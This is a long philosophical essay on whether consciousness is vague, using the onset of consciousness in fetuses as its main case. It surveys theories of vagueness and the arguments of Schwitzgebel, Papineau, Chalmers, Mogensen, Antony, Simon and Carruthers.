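Epistemicists think that vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can find. On their view, one of the 22,982,400 steps is false. A fetus might be unconscious at second 14,212,803, about 23½ weeks after fertilisation, and conscious at the next. Timothy Williamson argues that no one could know which second is the last unconscious one, because knowledge needs a margin for error. Suppose someone correctly judges, at that second, that the fetus is not conscious. She would have made the same judgement a second later, when it would have been false, so she was right only by luck.

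This keeps ordinary logic, in which every statement is either true or false, but it is hard to see why the boundary would fall at one second and not the next. Williamson thinks that the boundaries of a word depend on how people use it, in ways too complicated for anyone to work out. If that is true of "conscious", then the word might have applied to the fetus earlier or later if people had spoken slightly differently, even with no difference in the fetus itself. An exact start of this kind need not involve any striking event in the fetus. Nature may help to fix the boundaries of some words, as it does for the names of chemical substances, but for "conscious" this would require a suitable boundary in nature.

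Supervaluationists think that the meaning of a vague word leaves its exact boundary undecided, so there are many acceptable ways of making "conscious" exact. A statement is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. Suppose there is one for each second between 22 and 26 weeks after fertilisation, and it puts the start of consciousness at that second. A different step fails on each, so each of the 2,419,200 steps in those four weeks is neither true nor false. The claim that every step holds is false, because some step fails on each of them.

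For supervaluationists, it is true that there is a last unconscious second, because there is one on every acceptable way of making "conscious" exact. But it isn't true of any particular second that it is the last. Similarly, it is true at 24 weeks that the fetus either is or isn't conscious, although neither alternative is true. Supervaluationists deny that this brings back a sharp boundary, because they count a boundary as sharp only if it is true of some particular second that it is the last. Critics find it hard to understand how there could be a last second without any particular second being the last.

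Perkins explains how supervaluationism could apply to a fetus with a definite pattern of brain activity, when it is unsettled whether having that pattern counts as having an experience. For example, if consciousness requires neurons to oscillate together at about 40 hertz, as Francis Crick and Christof Koch once suggested, it might be unsettled whether 39.87 hertz is enough.

Some philosophers hold that truth itself comes in degrees, from 0 for completely false to 1 for completely true. On this view, "it is not conscious" becomes less true as the fetus develops. On a standard version of the theory, if the second part of an "if … then" statement is less true than the first, the whole statement falls short of complete truth by the difference. If the truth of "it is not conscious" falls evenly from 1 to 0 over the whole pregnancy, it drops by one part in 22,982,400 each second, so every step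 is about 0.99999996 true. If the change takes less time, the steps within that time are less true, and the rest are completely true.

| Time in which "it is not conscious" goes from completely true to completely false | Number of steps | How true each step is |
|---|---|---|
| 266 days | 22,982,400 | 0.99999996 |
| Ten weeks | 6,048,000 | 0.9999998 |
| One day | 86,400 | 0.99999 |
| One hour | 3,600 | 0.9997 |
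| One minute | 60 | 0.98 |
| One second | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row shows a perfectly sharp start, with one completely false step. In every other row the steps are very nearly true, which would explain why people accept them, but their shortfalls from full truth add up to 1 over the series. Degree theorists disagree about whether this makes the argument invalid or valid with premises that aren't quite true.

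This theory avoids a sudden switch from unconscious to conscious, but it still implies a last second at which "it is not conscious" is completely true. That second looks as arbitrary as the boundary the theory was supposed to remove. Supervaluationists have a similar problem about where the undecided period begins. Philosophers call this problem higher-order vagueness, and some respond that words such as "borderline" and "definitely" are vague too.

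The numbers also need explaining. Saying it is 0.5 true that a fetus is conscious doesn't mean that the fetus has half as much experience as a baby, or a 50% chance of having any. Nobody has shown what would make 0.5 correct and 0.51 wrong. On the standard version of this view, "the fetus either is or isn't conscious" would also be only half true, which many people find unacceptable.

Contextualists focus on the person making the judgements. Suppose an observer looks at scans of a developing brain, one for each second, and says each time whether it is conscious yet. At some point she switches from "no" to "yes". Diana Raffman suggests that this switch also changes how the observer would classify the previous few scans, so that she would now call them conscious too. She therefore never puts two neighbouring scans in different categories at the same time. Hans Kamp, an earlier contextualist,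 thought that each step is true when someone considers it, but that the general claim that all the steps are true is false. On these accounts, any line between the last unconscious second and the first conscious one moves with the speaker's situation and never falls between the two seconds she is comparing.

This is a good explanation of why each step seems true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the objection that the explanation deals with how people behave when they go through a series, not with the series itself. The objection is especially strong for consciousness, because whether a fetus feels a needle doesn't depend on whether an observer changes her mind about a scan. Contextualists can say that only the use of the word shifts, but they then need to add an account of the fetus itself. Some combine contextualism with epistemicism or a form of supervaluationism.

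All four theories offer a way to resist the argument if "conscious" is vague in the way that "bald" is, but none of them shows that it is vague in that way. The argument might instead fail because something changes abruptly at one of the steps.

### Schwitzgebel's four options

To argue that consciousness is vague, Schwitzgebel begins with a choice between four options:

- **A sharp line.** Some things are determinately conscious, all others are determinately not conscious, and nothing is in between. He calls this "saltation", meaning a leap.
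- **Indeterminacy.** Some things are determinately conscious and some determinately are not, but there are borderline cases between them.
- **Panpsychism.** Everything is conscious, including electrons.
- **Eliminativism.** Nothing is conscious, perhaps because the concept is too confused to apply to anything.

One of these must be correct, because if some things are conscious and others aren't, the division between them is either sharp or not. The same options apply to the stages of one life. Either none of them is conscious, all of them are, or consciousness has a sharp or an indeterminate start. A person could hold that every stage is conscious without being a panpsychist. Reber and colleagues, for instance, think that all living things are conscious and nothing else is. This view avoids a start within a human life, but it leaves open whether the first living thing became conscious at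 an exact moment.

Schwitzgebel finds panpsychism and eliminativism very hard to believe, and he thinks a sharp line fits badly with how gradually brains and behaviour change. He therefore rejects all three in favour of indeterminacy. He also argues for indeterminacy directly, based on how consciousness seems to depend on the brain.

### From a graded basis to borderline cases

Schwitzgebel argues that consciousness probably depends on something that comes in degrees, with no exact amount that marks the boundary, just as no exact number of hairs marks the boundary of baldness. Theories of consciousness differ on what it depends on, but in most of them it is something that comes in degrees. Daniel Dennett, for example, compared consciousness to fame. On his view, a mental state is conscious if enough of the brain's other systems, such as memory and speech, can use it, but it is hard to say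 exactly how many systems have to use it, or for how long.

The same is true of theories that link consciousness to learning. One test is whether an animal can connect two events separated by a gap in time. A theorist who requires this ability has to say how long the gap must be and how reliably the animal must succeed. In each case, a creature is conscious if it has enough of some feature, but nothing in the theory fixes exactly how much is enough. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Michael Tye's *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* makes the same argument about brain-wide activity and concludes that borderline cases are inevitable, whereas Schwitzgebel says only that they are likely.

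The weaker conclusion is right. Babies gain weight in tiny amounts, so weighing at least three kilograms also has a graded basis, but it has an exact boundary. A graded basis leads to borderline cases only if there is no exact threshold, and some theories of consciousness imply one. According to integrated information theory, for example, two conscious systems can become one at an exact strength of coupling.

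The argument also depends on what kind of thing consciousness is. If it is an extra feature of the world, connected to the brain by laws of nature, those laws might set an exact threshold. Perkins argues that strong forms of dualism, the view that consciousness is something over and above the physical, rule out borderline cases, while physicalists can easily allow them. Schwitzgebel accepts that his argument is for people who think consciousness arises from ordinary biological or functional processes. Many scientists who study fetuses and babies think this, so the argument is quite strong for them. They would need a specific reason to expect an exact threshold, and most of their theories don't include one.

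Schwitzgebel expects to find borderline consciousness in development, among other places. He argues that if the egg isn't conscious and the newborn is, and if researchers continue to find no perfectly sharp change that brings consciousness, then "we might expect a period during which the fetus is borderline conscious". He supposes that the nervous system must have developed to some extent by then, but says that the period's timing and length depend on which theory of consciousness is true. He doesn't commit himself to borderline consciousness in fetuses or in any other particular group.

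The rival accounts of when consciousness starts would give very different borderline periods. If consciousness depends on the connections between the thalamus and the cortex, which take at least ten weeks to develop, the period could last for much of the third trimester. If a mature fetal brain only needs waking, as Mellor and colleagues think, the period might be a few minutes after birth. If consciousness requires simple concepts of one's own mental states, the period would have to be in infancy. Schwitzgebel places any borderline period before birth only because he assumes that newborns are determinately conscious.

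Even if one of these accounts is correct, the borderline period would have no exact starting second, and asking for one would be much like asking for the exact second consciousness began.

### Not knowing which property the word names

The philosopher David Papineau thinks that consciousness is indeterminate for a different reason. Schwitzgebel quotes his example of a traditional Inuit word for whale oil. Traders later introduced a petroleum product that looked like whale oil and did the same job. The old word applied to this product if it had meant anything with the right appearance and use, but not if it had meant a substance with a certain biological or chemical nature. Until then, that nature had always occurred together with that appearance and use, so nothing in how people had used the word settled which meaning it had.

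The oil case differs from baldness, where everyone agrees that hair is what matters and the only question is how much. Schwitzgebel calls the baldness type "in-betweenness indeterminacy". He calls the oil type "kind indeterminacy", because there are two perfectly good properties and it is unsettled which one the word refers to.

Papineau, in *Could There Be A Science of Consciousness?*, argues that "conscious" and "pain" are like the word for whale oil. Researchers identify the physical basis of pain by looking for something that is present whenever people say they are in pain and absent whenever they say they aren't. This rules out many candidates, such as a type of brain activity that occurs only in stabbing pains, because people also report other pains. But whenever people feel pain, they have both a particular kind of activity in living cells and a pattern of organisation that other materials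 could share. Because the two always occur together in humans, human reports can't show which is pain.

Papineau imagines a being made of silicon with the same organisation as a human. If someone pricks it with a pin, it will say that it is in pain. It would say this whether pain is the organisation, in which case it is in pain, or human cellular activity, in which case it isn't. Papineau doesn't think a hidden fact settles the matter, because nothing about the word "pain" determines which property it names. *No way into Moggy's mind*, a Times Higher Education review of his earlier book, reports his view that even an omniscient God couldn't decide whether such a being is conscious. On this view, the vagueness is in the human concept, not in what the being is going through.

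Chin (2015), in *Borderline consciousness, phenomenal consciousness, and artificial consciousness*, describes a similar difficulty about fetuses. Three structures that researchers have proposed as the basis of consciousness develop one after another, and each builds on the earlier ones. Conscious adults belong to all three of the groups that these structures define. If Papineau is right about the word, and it could equally well name any of the three, the start would look like this:

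| Gestational age | Indirect links to the cortex, through the subplate | Direct links from the thalamus to the cortex | Steady, synchronised activity in the direct links | Is the fetus conscious? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before about 16 weeks | no | no | no | No |
| About 16 to 23 weeks | yes | no | no | Unsettled |
| About 23 to 28 weeks | yes | yes | no | Unsettled |
| After about 28 weeks | yes | yes | yes | Yes |

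Here the start is indeterminate for about twelve weeks, and would be even if each structure appeared in an instant. This period would have definite stages, because the fetus acquires one candidate at 16 weeks, another at 23 and the last at 28. In-betweenness indeterminacy would have no such stages, because there would be one agreed property and a fetus would gradually come to have enough of it. Both kinds of indeterminacy could also occur together, in which case the boundaries between the rows of the table would also be vague.

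Chin thinks scientists may settle the matter by stipulation, with different groups choosing different structures to suit their research. This would make their claims clearer, but it wouldn't help a doctor who wants to know whether a needle hurts a 20-week fetus, because redefining "conscious" doesn't change anything in the fetus.

Papineau's method can rule out some candidates. The direct links between the thalamus and the cortex, for instance, aren't sufficient for experience, since adults still have them in dreamless sleep. The subplate is harder to test because it has mostly disappeared by the time anyone can report an experience. So some of what looks like unsettled meaning may be a lack of evidence.

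Differences in speed might make a better case for kind indeterminacy in babies. Suppose consciousness involves spreading information around the brain. In adults the information spreads widely and quickly, but five-month-olds' brains respond much more slowly to a briefly shown face. These babies may be conscious if "conscious" refers to the spreading at any speed, but not if it refers only to rapid spreading. Adults' reports might not show which of these the word refers to, at least if information spreads quickly in the brains of all the adults who give them.

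Schwitzgebel doubts that there is much kind indeterminacy in consciousness. He thinks that pains, visual experiences and vivid thoughts share one obvious property, and that the word "consciousness" names it even though nobody knows its physical basis. If he is right, only the property's boundaries are unclear. Even if Papineau is right instead, Schwitzgebel can still say that each candidate property has a graded basis and its own borderline cases.

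### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Philosophers can also use borderline consciousness to answer arguments about other gradual changes, such as David Chalmers's "fading qualia" argument ("qualia" are the felt qualities of experience). Chalmers uses it to argue that consciousness depends on how a brain is organised, not on what it is made of.

He imagines Dave, who is watching a loud and colourful basketball game. Someone replaces Dave's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that do exactly the same job, so his behaviour never changes. The final result, Robot, has no neurons at all. If Robot isn't conscious, Dave's experience must have disappeared somewhere along the way. Chalmers considers two ways this could happen:

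1. It disappears suddenly when one more chip goes in. Chalmers thinks this would require an arbitrary jump in the laws of nature, unlike any found elsewhere.
2. It fades. Halfway through, a person called Joe sees the players' bright red uniforms as a tepid pink. But Joe's brain works just as Dave's does, so he sincerely says that he sees bright red. Chalmers finds it extremely implausible that a rational person could be so wrong about his own experience.

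He concludes that Robot is conscious. (He has a separate argument that Robot's experience would also be the same as Dave's.)

Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, suggests that it may be indeterminate, halfway through, whether Joe has Dave's vivid experience, but determinate that he has no other. Instead of seeing pink, Joe sees either bright red or nothing, and there is no fact about which. He is therefore not clearly a conscious person who is badly mistaken about what he feels. No particular chip ends the experience either, at least if supervaluationists are right about vagueness.

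Mogensen supports this with the view that an experience just is a certain pattern of brain activity. As the chips go in, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it is still a pattern of *brain* activity. He compares this to gradually replacing the bronze in a statue of Aristotle with gold. At some stage it is indeterminate whether the pedestal holds a bronze statue of Aristotle, but it never holds a bronze statue of anyone else.

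An epistemicist can't say quite the same thing, because on that view one of the chips does end the experience. Mogensen argues that this isn't as strange as it sounds. Suppose someone keeps writing a sentence about Teru's bright yellow socks, pressing more lightly each time, until the pencil leaves no mark. The writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes don't get paler. Similarly, what carries an experience might slowly degrade while the experience stays vivid until there is nothing left to carry it. Mogensen also explains why Bostrom's idea of a shrinking quantity of experience wouldn't answer Chalmers. If a shrinking experience keeps its character, either Robot still has some of it or it vanishes suddenly at the last step.

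Mogensen doesn't apply his picture to fetuses, but it is useful for thinking about them. An indeterminate start doesn't have to lead into very faint experience. Joe is on the borderline between a vivid experience and none, and a fetus could likewise be on the borderline between severe pain and no experience at all. The cases aren't exactly parallel, because the organisation of Joe's brain stays fixed while a fetus's changes every day, so a fetus's first definite experiences could still be faint.

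Mogensen's reply to Chalmers also relies on holism, the view that the parts of an experience are conscious only because they belong to the whole. Without holism, the reply would be in trouble if all the chips went first into the parts of Dave's brain that deal with vision. One might then expect Joe to go on hearing the crowd but to see nothing, while insisting that he can see, and Chalmers's objection would return. On the holist view, Joe's hearing can't remain determinately conscious when it is indeterminate whether he has the whole experience.

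Holism is controversial, but Chalmers accepts it, so he can't easily object to it. Supporters of recurrent processing theory would probably reject it, since they think activity within the visual areas can be enough for seeing. But Mogensen points out that people might not be able to report or notice experiences produced in this way, which would undermine Chalmers's assumption that conscious people generally judge their own experiences correctly. Mogensen's reply allows someone who thinks Robot lacks experience to resist this argument, but it doesn't show that they are right.

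## Arguments that consciousness cannot be partial, and the replies

People who try to imagine a fetus on the borderline of consciousness usually end up imagining one that is either conscious or not. A fetus that feels even a vague warmth is already conscious, and without the warmth it feels nothing. Schwitzgebel describes the same difficulty with waking from dreamless sleep. We imagine nothing, then nothing, then something, and a half-something seems to be a something already. He believes that borderline cases exist, but he finds this intuition compelling. In a 2009 blog post, *One reason I'm worried about my concept*, he had trouble making sense of the vagueness that gradual change seemed to require.

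Nobody has this trouble with baldness. Chin adds that no one expects research to discover exactly how few hairs make a person bald, but people do expect science to find out whether an octopus or a late-stage fetus is conscious. Chin quotes Chalmers, who says of the experiences of mice and viruses, "These are not matters for stipulation."

One explanation of the intuition is that consciousness has a sharp boundary. Schwitzgebel knows of only two sustained arguments against borderline cases, one by the philosopher Michael Antony and one by Simon. Both start from how hard it is to conceive of a borderline case.

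### Antony's argument from competence

Antony's *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague?* (2008) gives four conditions that anyone must meet to conceive of borderline cases of anything, and argues that the concept of a conscious state can't satisfy all of them. In outline, the argument is this:

1. Anyone competent with a vague concept can conceive of clear cases, clear non-cases and borderline cases of it.
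2. To conceive of the borderline cases, a person has to represent a series in which some part or property changes gradually, as the amount of hair does in a row of men from hairy to bald.
3. With conscious states, nothing can play the part of the hair.
4. We are competent with the concept of a conscious state.
5. Therefore the concept is sharp.

Antony then extends the conclusion to conscious creatures.

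Antony defends the third premise by considering which features could vary along the series. Felt qualities and points of view don't work, because anything that has them is already conscious, so the series would have no unconscious members. Physical features can change gradually from one member to the next. For example, each brain in a series of fetal brains could have a few more fibres running from the thalamus to the cortex than the one before. But he thinks this is the wrong sort of series, because our concept of consciousness is neutral between theories. Materialists, dualists and idealists (who think reality is fundamentally mental) all use it. A dualist could watch the fibres grow one by one and still believe that experience arrived all at once at some point.

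A great deal would follow if he were right. Antony (2006), in *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness*, argues that if our concept of a conscious state is sharp, and is correct in being sharp, then the common versions of three familiar theories are false:

- The identity theory says that consciousness is a complex physical state of the brain.
- Functionalism says that it is a complex pattern of causes and effects, whatever carries the pattern out.
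- Dualism says that it is something extra, which laws of nature connect with complex states of one of these kinds.

The complex states are vague, so something sharp can't match them exactly. Most proposals about when consciousness begins would be in trouble too, because they tie it to something like a working network or continuous activity in the cortex. At best they would be approximately right. (The philosopher Philip Goff reaches a similar result for dualists in *Orthodox property dualism+the linguistic theory of vagueness=panpsychism* (2014), provided they think vagueness comes from language.)

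The argument requires our concept of consciousness to be correct as well as sharp. If the concept is sharp but mistaken, the argument does not refute the theories, and we would have to change how we think about consciousness instead. Epistemicists have another reply. Mogensen points out that, on their view, a vague word applies to exactly the same things as some sharp word, so "conscious" could be a sharp word for the same states that a neuroscientist describes in vague terms.

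Simon agrees with Antony's conclusion but thinks the argument for it fails. Taken literally, he says, Antony's conditions require only that clear cases, borderline cases and non-cases have something in common, which is too easy to satisfy because they all exist. Antony seems to mean that there must be some dimension, such as amount of hair for "bald", that explains why one thing falls under the concept and another doesn't. That requirement may be too strict. Simon cites the philosopher Berit Brogaard, who argues that it would stop even "bald" from being vague.

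Simon also doubts the third premise, which depends on the speculative psychological claim that the information people mentally store under "conscious" includes nothing about matter or organisation. Someone might think that a conscious being must, by definition, have a fairly complex organisation, which rules out a pebble, and still find it conceivable that a creature as complex as a human being feels nothing. Degrees of complexity could then play the role for "conscious" that amounts of hair play for "bald". This objection seems right, and it leaves the third premise without much support.

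### What it would take to imagine a borderline state

Schwitzgebel replies to Antony that people who say they can't conceive of a borderline case of consciousness usually mean that they can't imagine what it would be like to be in such a state. But there is nothing determinate that a borderline state is like, so this test requires a borderline case to be a clear one. It is like asking for a sample of clear green that matches a shade only borderline green. Failing the test therefore doesn't show that borderline cases are impossible.

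He compares the complaint to that of a schoolchild who has just learned about imaginary numbers and objects that nobody can count 3i sheep. That is true, but imaginary numbers involve no contradiction, and physicists use them all the time. The idea of borderline consciousness involves no contradiction either.

Antony considered a similar objection, that we can't imagine borderline states only because we can't introspect them. He replied that a failure of introspection doesn't show that the boundary is vague. Schwitzgebel agrees, and argues for vagueness instead from the graded basis of consciousness and the difficulties of the alternatives. He complains that Antony still treats the question as one about what borderline states are like, which can't be answered.

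In a review of Tye's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Papineau gives a slightly different explanation of why we can't imagine borderline consciousness. Following Nagel, he says we can imagine a conscious state from the inside, by putting ourselves into a state that resembles it, or from the outside, by thinking about the creature or picturing it. Imagining a headache from the inside involves having something a little like a headache. So if someone managed to imagine a borderline state from the inside, her imagining would itself be only borderline conscious, and it would be unsettled whether she had succeeded. A reader of Schwitzgebel's 2009 post made much the same point. He thought it unremarkable that a fully conscious being can't imagine partial consciousness, just as a good guitarist can hardly recall being unable to form a chord.

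These replies are convincing when applied to imagining a borderline period from the inside. We should expect such attempts to fail whether or not fetuses pass through one, so the failure is no evidence for either view.

If real competence with a vague concept includes a good grasp of its borderline cases, Schwitzgebel would deny the fourth premise and say that we aren't fully competent with the concept of consciousness. People in 1500 understood gold, planets and living things poorly, but their words still referred to them. They might have thought that lead shades gradually into gold and that the line between living and non-living things is sharp, when the truth is closer to the reverse. Similarly, "conscious" could refer to a real property whose boundaries we don't yet understand.

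Defenders of a sharp boundary can make a more specific objection by comparing consciousness with baldness. If two men are bald, the one with slightly more hair is closer to being a borderline case. But it is hard to think of two conscious people who differ in how close they are to being borderline conscious. A woman with a faint itch seems just as far from the boundary as a woman in agony.

Schwitzgebel replies that a category can be vague even if its familiar cases are all equally clear. Cars, buses and bicycles all seem equally clear cases of vehicles, though it is doubtful whether a piece of cardboard used as a sled is one. If consciousness works the same way, its familiar cases could all be equally clear, and the unclear ones might be rare or hard to notice. A newborn and an adult could then be equally far from the border, even if the newborn had been a borderline case some weeks earlier.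 He also mentions that less vivid or less widely broadcast states might be closer to the border, but he prefers not to rely on this possibility.

Schwitzgebel can't yet describe a borderline state in any detail. If we knew that the workspace theory was true, and that a workspace of one size was clearly enough for consciousness and a much smaller one clearly wasn't, we could study the sizes in between and get used to calling them borderline. If such states had ever mattered to us, we might even have an everyday word for them, and he suggests "mizzy".

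### Simon's argument from zombies

Describing a half-sized workspace would be a way to conceive of borderline consciousness from the outside, but Simon argues that no such description could show why a case of consciousness is borderline. He begins with how people recognise borderline cases of other words. In a room of European men of ordinary heights, someone who hears that Al is five feet ten can see why it is unclear whether he is tall. Similarly, anyone who knows the word "orange" and is shown a shade between orange and red can see why it is a borderline case. Simon calls a description that shows why a case is borderline a positive characterization. "He is a borderline case of being tall" doesn't count, because it gives no indication of why the case is borderline.

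Simon thinks that every borderline case of every word has a positive characterization, because of what vagueness is. On his account, part of what makes a man borderline tall is that people who know his height can appropriately take certain attitudes towards him, such as withholding judgement. This would explain why competent speakers can be sensitive to vagueness, without requiring them to be infallible. For example, reasonable people disagree about whether "water" means anything watery or only a certain chemical substance. On the first view, a thick mixture of mud and water may be a borderline case. On the second, a borderline case might be a clear liquid that is three-quarters water and one-quarter something that looks just like it.

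The other ingredient is the zombie, a philosopher's invention that is physically identical to a human being but has no experience. Many philosophers think zombies are conceivable, in the sense that nobody could rule them out by reasoning from the physical facts alone. Simon argues:

1. Every borderline case has a positive characterization.
2. No physical description, even together with all the rules for using the words involved, allows anyone to rule out that everything is determinately a zombie.
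3. A positive characterization of a borderline case of "conscious", together with those rules, would allow someone to work out that the creature is a borderline case, and therefore isn't determinately a zombie.
4. So no physical description is a positive characterization of a borderline case of "conscious".
5. No other kind of description is one either.
6. Therefore "conscious" has no borderline cases.

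"Physical description" here includes how a thing is organised and how it changes over time. The fourth step therefore covers nearly every proposed borderline case, including a signal that has almost reached enough of the brain to count as broadcast, a person falling asleep as an EEG records it, and a fish. It would also cover a fetus whose thalamocortical connections are half formed, and a zombie fetus could fit the same description.

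Simon supports the fifth step by examining the remaining descriptions, which he sorts into three groups. Some include the claim that a case is borderline without showing that it is. Suppose consciousness is identical to brain waves of roughly 40 hertz, and someone describes a creature as having borderline waves of this kind. It follows that the creature is borderline conscious, but only because the description includes the identity, which isn't part of the meaning of "conscious".

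Other descriptions pass the problem on. One could say that a fetus definitely feels either pain or nothing at all, and that it is vague which. But then one needs a positive characterization of borderline pain, and that is no easier to find. (Mogensen's account of Joe, who sees either a bright red uniform or nothing, has this form, although Mogensen backs it up with a physical description of Joe's brain.)

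The remaining descriptions rely on our not knowing whether someone is having an experience. Tye used the example of a person with headphones who hears quieter and quieter sounds until she is unsure whether she has heard anything. Another example is the state between sleeping and waking, which Italians call *dormiveglia*. Simon accepts that some of these may be borderline cases, but the descriptions don't show that they are, because each is compatible with an exact cut-off that nobody can detect.

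An advantage of Simon's argument is that it doesn't require zombies to be possible. Many materialists reply to the usual zombie arguments against materialism by saying that zombies are conceivable but couldn't exist, much as someone who knows no chemistry can conceive of water without hydrogen. This reply doesn't affect Simon's argument, which relies only on what people can work out from a description.

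The weak point is the first premise. If no physical description can rule out that everything is a zombie, then no physical description of a wide-awake adult shows that she is conscious, yet she determinately is. So the gap between physical descriptions and consciousness affects clear cases as well as borderline ones, and nobody concludes that there are no clear cases. Simon can answer that borderline cases are different because being borderline is partly a matter of how speakers ought to respond. But his evidence for this comes from the simplicity of the resulting theory and from words such as "tall", "rich" and "orange", whose borderline cases people can readily describe. He calls "phenomenally conscious" extraordinary in having so few connections with physical descriptions, so it would be a little surprising if its borderline cases were as easy to describe as those of "tall". Schwitzgebel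 similarly objects that Simon moves too quickly from our inability to characterise borderline cases to the conclusion that there probably aren't any.

Simon acknowledges that his fifth step is provisional. He knows of no general reason why every other description must fail, and he takes seriously the possibility that someone will describe a borderline case in words not yet invented. His example is Russellian monism, the view that physics describes how matter is structured and behaves but not what it is like in itself, and that this hidden nature explains consciousness. If that view is true, concepts of the hidden nature might reveal borderline cases.

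Simon argues only that "conscious" isn't *vague*, and he leaves open that it might be indeterminate in some other way. In particular, Papineau and Chin believe it is unsettled which property the word refers to, and Simon postpones that question. (Antony argues against Papineau on this in *Papineau on the vagueness of phenomenal concepts* (2006).) So a person could accept every step of Simon's argument and still think that a 20-week fetus is neither determinately conscious nor determinately unconscious.

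### The comparison with life

Papineau asks why thinking about a half-working brain from the outside shouldn't count as conceiving of borderline consciousness. Someone may answer that consciousness is sharp and half-working brains are not, so they can't be the same thing. But anyone who answers this way is assuming that consciousness is sharp, which is what they were supposed to show.

In the nineteenth century, he says, many people would have denied that anything could be borderline alive, because they thought living things contained a vital force that a thing either had or lacked. Biologists have since abandoned the idea of a vital force, and people are now happy to call viruses borderline cases of life. The conviction that consciousness is all-or-nothing might similarly come from a belief in dualism that people are only partly aware of holding.

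Tye rejects this comparison. He once defended borderline cases of consciousness himself, as Schwitzgebel recalls in *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* (2021), but he now thinks that a sharp boundary best explains our failure to conceive of any, and that all matter has a basic form of consciousness. He objects that there turned out to be no vital force, so a parallel change in our view of consciousness would mean that nobody had ever felt anything, which is absurd. Papineau replies that people discovered that being alive had never involved a vital force, not that nothing was alive, and that we might likewise discover that feeling pain doesn't involve anything non-physical.

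Papineau's reply is good, but the comparison with life shows only that an intuition of a sharp boundary can be mistaken. People changed their minds about life because biologists explained growth, reproduction and inheritance without a vital force. Nobody has yet explained experience well enough to dispel the intuition about it, and perhaps nobody will.

Antony thinks that our concept of life has changed since 1750, when no one would have recognised a virus as a borderline case, and that our concept of consciousness might change in the same way as science advances. Simon objects that people might either start using an old word, such as "alive", for a new and vaguer concept or notice that the word had been vague all along.

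If "alive" was already vague in 1750, it had borderline cases that even its most competent users couldn't have conceived of, so Antony's first premise is false. Simon's first premise could still be true, because if those people had been able to understand a description of a virus, they would have seen why it was a borderline case. But then our inability to produce such a description for consciousness now is little evidence that none exists. And if the concept of life did change, Antony's argument applies only to today's concept of consciousness and wouldn't show that a fetus becomes conscious at an exact moment. Schwitzgebel concludes that he and Antony may not fundamentally disagree.

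### Whether borderline cases can be known

Antony and Simon both assume that borderline cases are in some way open to view. The logic of vagueness gives a reason to be careful with this assumption, because it is hard to combine two claims about what people can know:

- *Knowability*: if something is a borderline case, a competent person could know that it is.
- *Preclusion*: if it is borderline whether something is so, nobody can know that it is so, and nobody can know that it isn't.

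Both sound reasonable. We can often tell that a man is borderline bald, and we don't think that anyone could then know that he is bald. But together the two claims have an unacceptable consequence, which emerges when we ask about a borderline case of being borderline:

1. Suppose it is borderline whether a certain fetus is borderline conscious.
2. By preclusion, nobody can know that the fetus is borderline conscious, and nobody can know that it isn't.
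3. By knowability, if it were borderline conscious, somebody could know that it was. Nobody can, so it isn't borderline conscious.
4. By knowability again, somebody could know that the supposition in step 1 is true.
5. That person could work through steps 2 and 3, and would then know that the fetus isn't borderline conscious.
6. But step 2 says that nobody can know this. So the supposition is false.

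(The fifth step assumes that people can know the two claims themselves, and can know what they correctly deduce from things they know.)

The same argument applies to examples other than consciousness. It shows that it is never borderline whether a man is borderline bald, so the loss of one particular hair would take him from clearly not bald to borderline. That is hardly more believable than an exact number of hairs for baldness itself, so we have to reject one of the two claims.

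Christian Ryan Lee gives a good defence of preclusion in *Excluded knowledge*. (This isn't the Andrew Lee who writes about degrees of consciousness.) He argues that when something is vague, competent speakers who consider it will be ambivalent about it, and that a person who is ambivalent about something doesn't know it. He also replies to David Barnett, who offered examples of people knowing things that are vague. If Lee is right, knowability is false, and nobody can know that some borderline cases are borderline.

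Antony's supporters could retreat to a weaker claim, that every vague word has *some* borderline cases that a competent person can recognise, such as a man halfway between hairy and bald. The derivation doesn't refute this claim, because its third and fourth steps require that a competent person can recognise every borderline case. The weaker claim would be enough for Antony, since he says nobody can conceive of even one borderline case of consciousness.

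Still, it is no longer obvious why the weaker claim should be true of every word. According to Schwitzgebel, the philosopher Geoffrey Hall's criticism of Antony and Simon concerns the logic of vagueness and its relation to knowledge. Papineau says Hall explores how the vagueness of consciousness might spread upwards and prevent anyone from definitely knowing a borderline case. If it spread far enough, there would be borderline cases, but nobody could recognise any of them. Nobody has shown that consciousness is like this, but anyone who argues from our failure to recognise borderline cases has to give a reason why it isn't.

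Simon's claim covers every borderline case, so he is more vulnerable. He can reply that he never said competent speakers always know which cases are borderline. They may not know the rules that govern their own words, so a description could be a positive characterization without anyone realising it. This reply protects his first premise but weakens his fifth step, which relies on his having found no suitable description in non-physical terms.

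Mogensen (2025) concludes that explicit arguments for a sharp boundary are few and face significant challenges. He adds that assuming sharpness comes close to begging the question against anyone who thinks consciousness is a kind of brain activity, because it is plainly vague what counts as brain activity. His assessment is fair for the premises that matter most. Neither Antony nor Simon has established that a borderline conscious state would have to be imaginable from the inside or identifiable as borderline from a physical description. It may well be true that nobody can imagine such a state and that no physical description identifies one.

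### Carruthers: an all-or-nothing concept and no fact of the matter

Carruthers accepts that the concept of consciousness is all-or-nothing, but he doesn't infer that every creature is either conscious or not. In *The Negative Semantic Argument*, a blog post, he concludes that for some creatures there is no fact of the matter. His reasoning has four steps:

1. In human adults, a conscious experience is a perception or feeling that the brain broadcasts widely, to the systems for reporting, reflecting and deciding.
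2. Other creatures have systems that resemble these to a greater or lesser degree, and in some respects more than in others.
3. It makes no sense to say that a creature's states are conscious to some degree.
4. Nothing in how we use the concept settles how close the resemblance has to be.

One could choose a degree of resemblance and call everything above it conscious, but Carruthers says this would be a stipulation and not a discovery. His main examples are animals, but in the comments under the post he says the same about human infants, young children and some adults with brain damage. He had earlier used a higher-order theory to argue that infants aren't phenomenally conscious. On the newer view, it is neither true nor false that a crying baby is in pain, if "pain" means a felt experience.

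Carruthers thinks that this "doesn't matter in the slightest". In his view, once psychologists know what infants can perceive and think, and how their minds work, there will be nothing more to know. People think otherwise because they imagine consciousness as an extra property that is either present or absent. He attributes this idea to the special first-person concepts that we use for our own experiences. He argues that a physical duplicate of a human being would have the same concepts and would also find zombies conceivable, so our being able to conceive of them is not evidence of an extra property.

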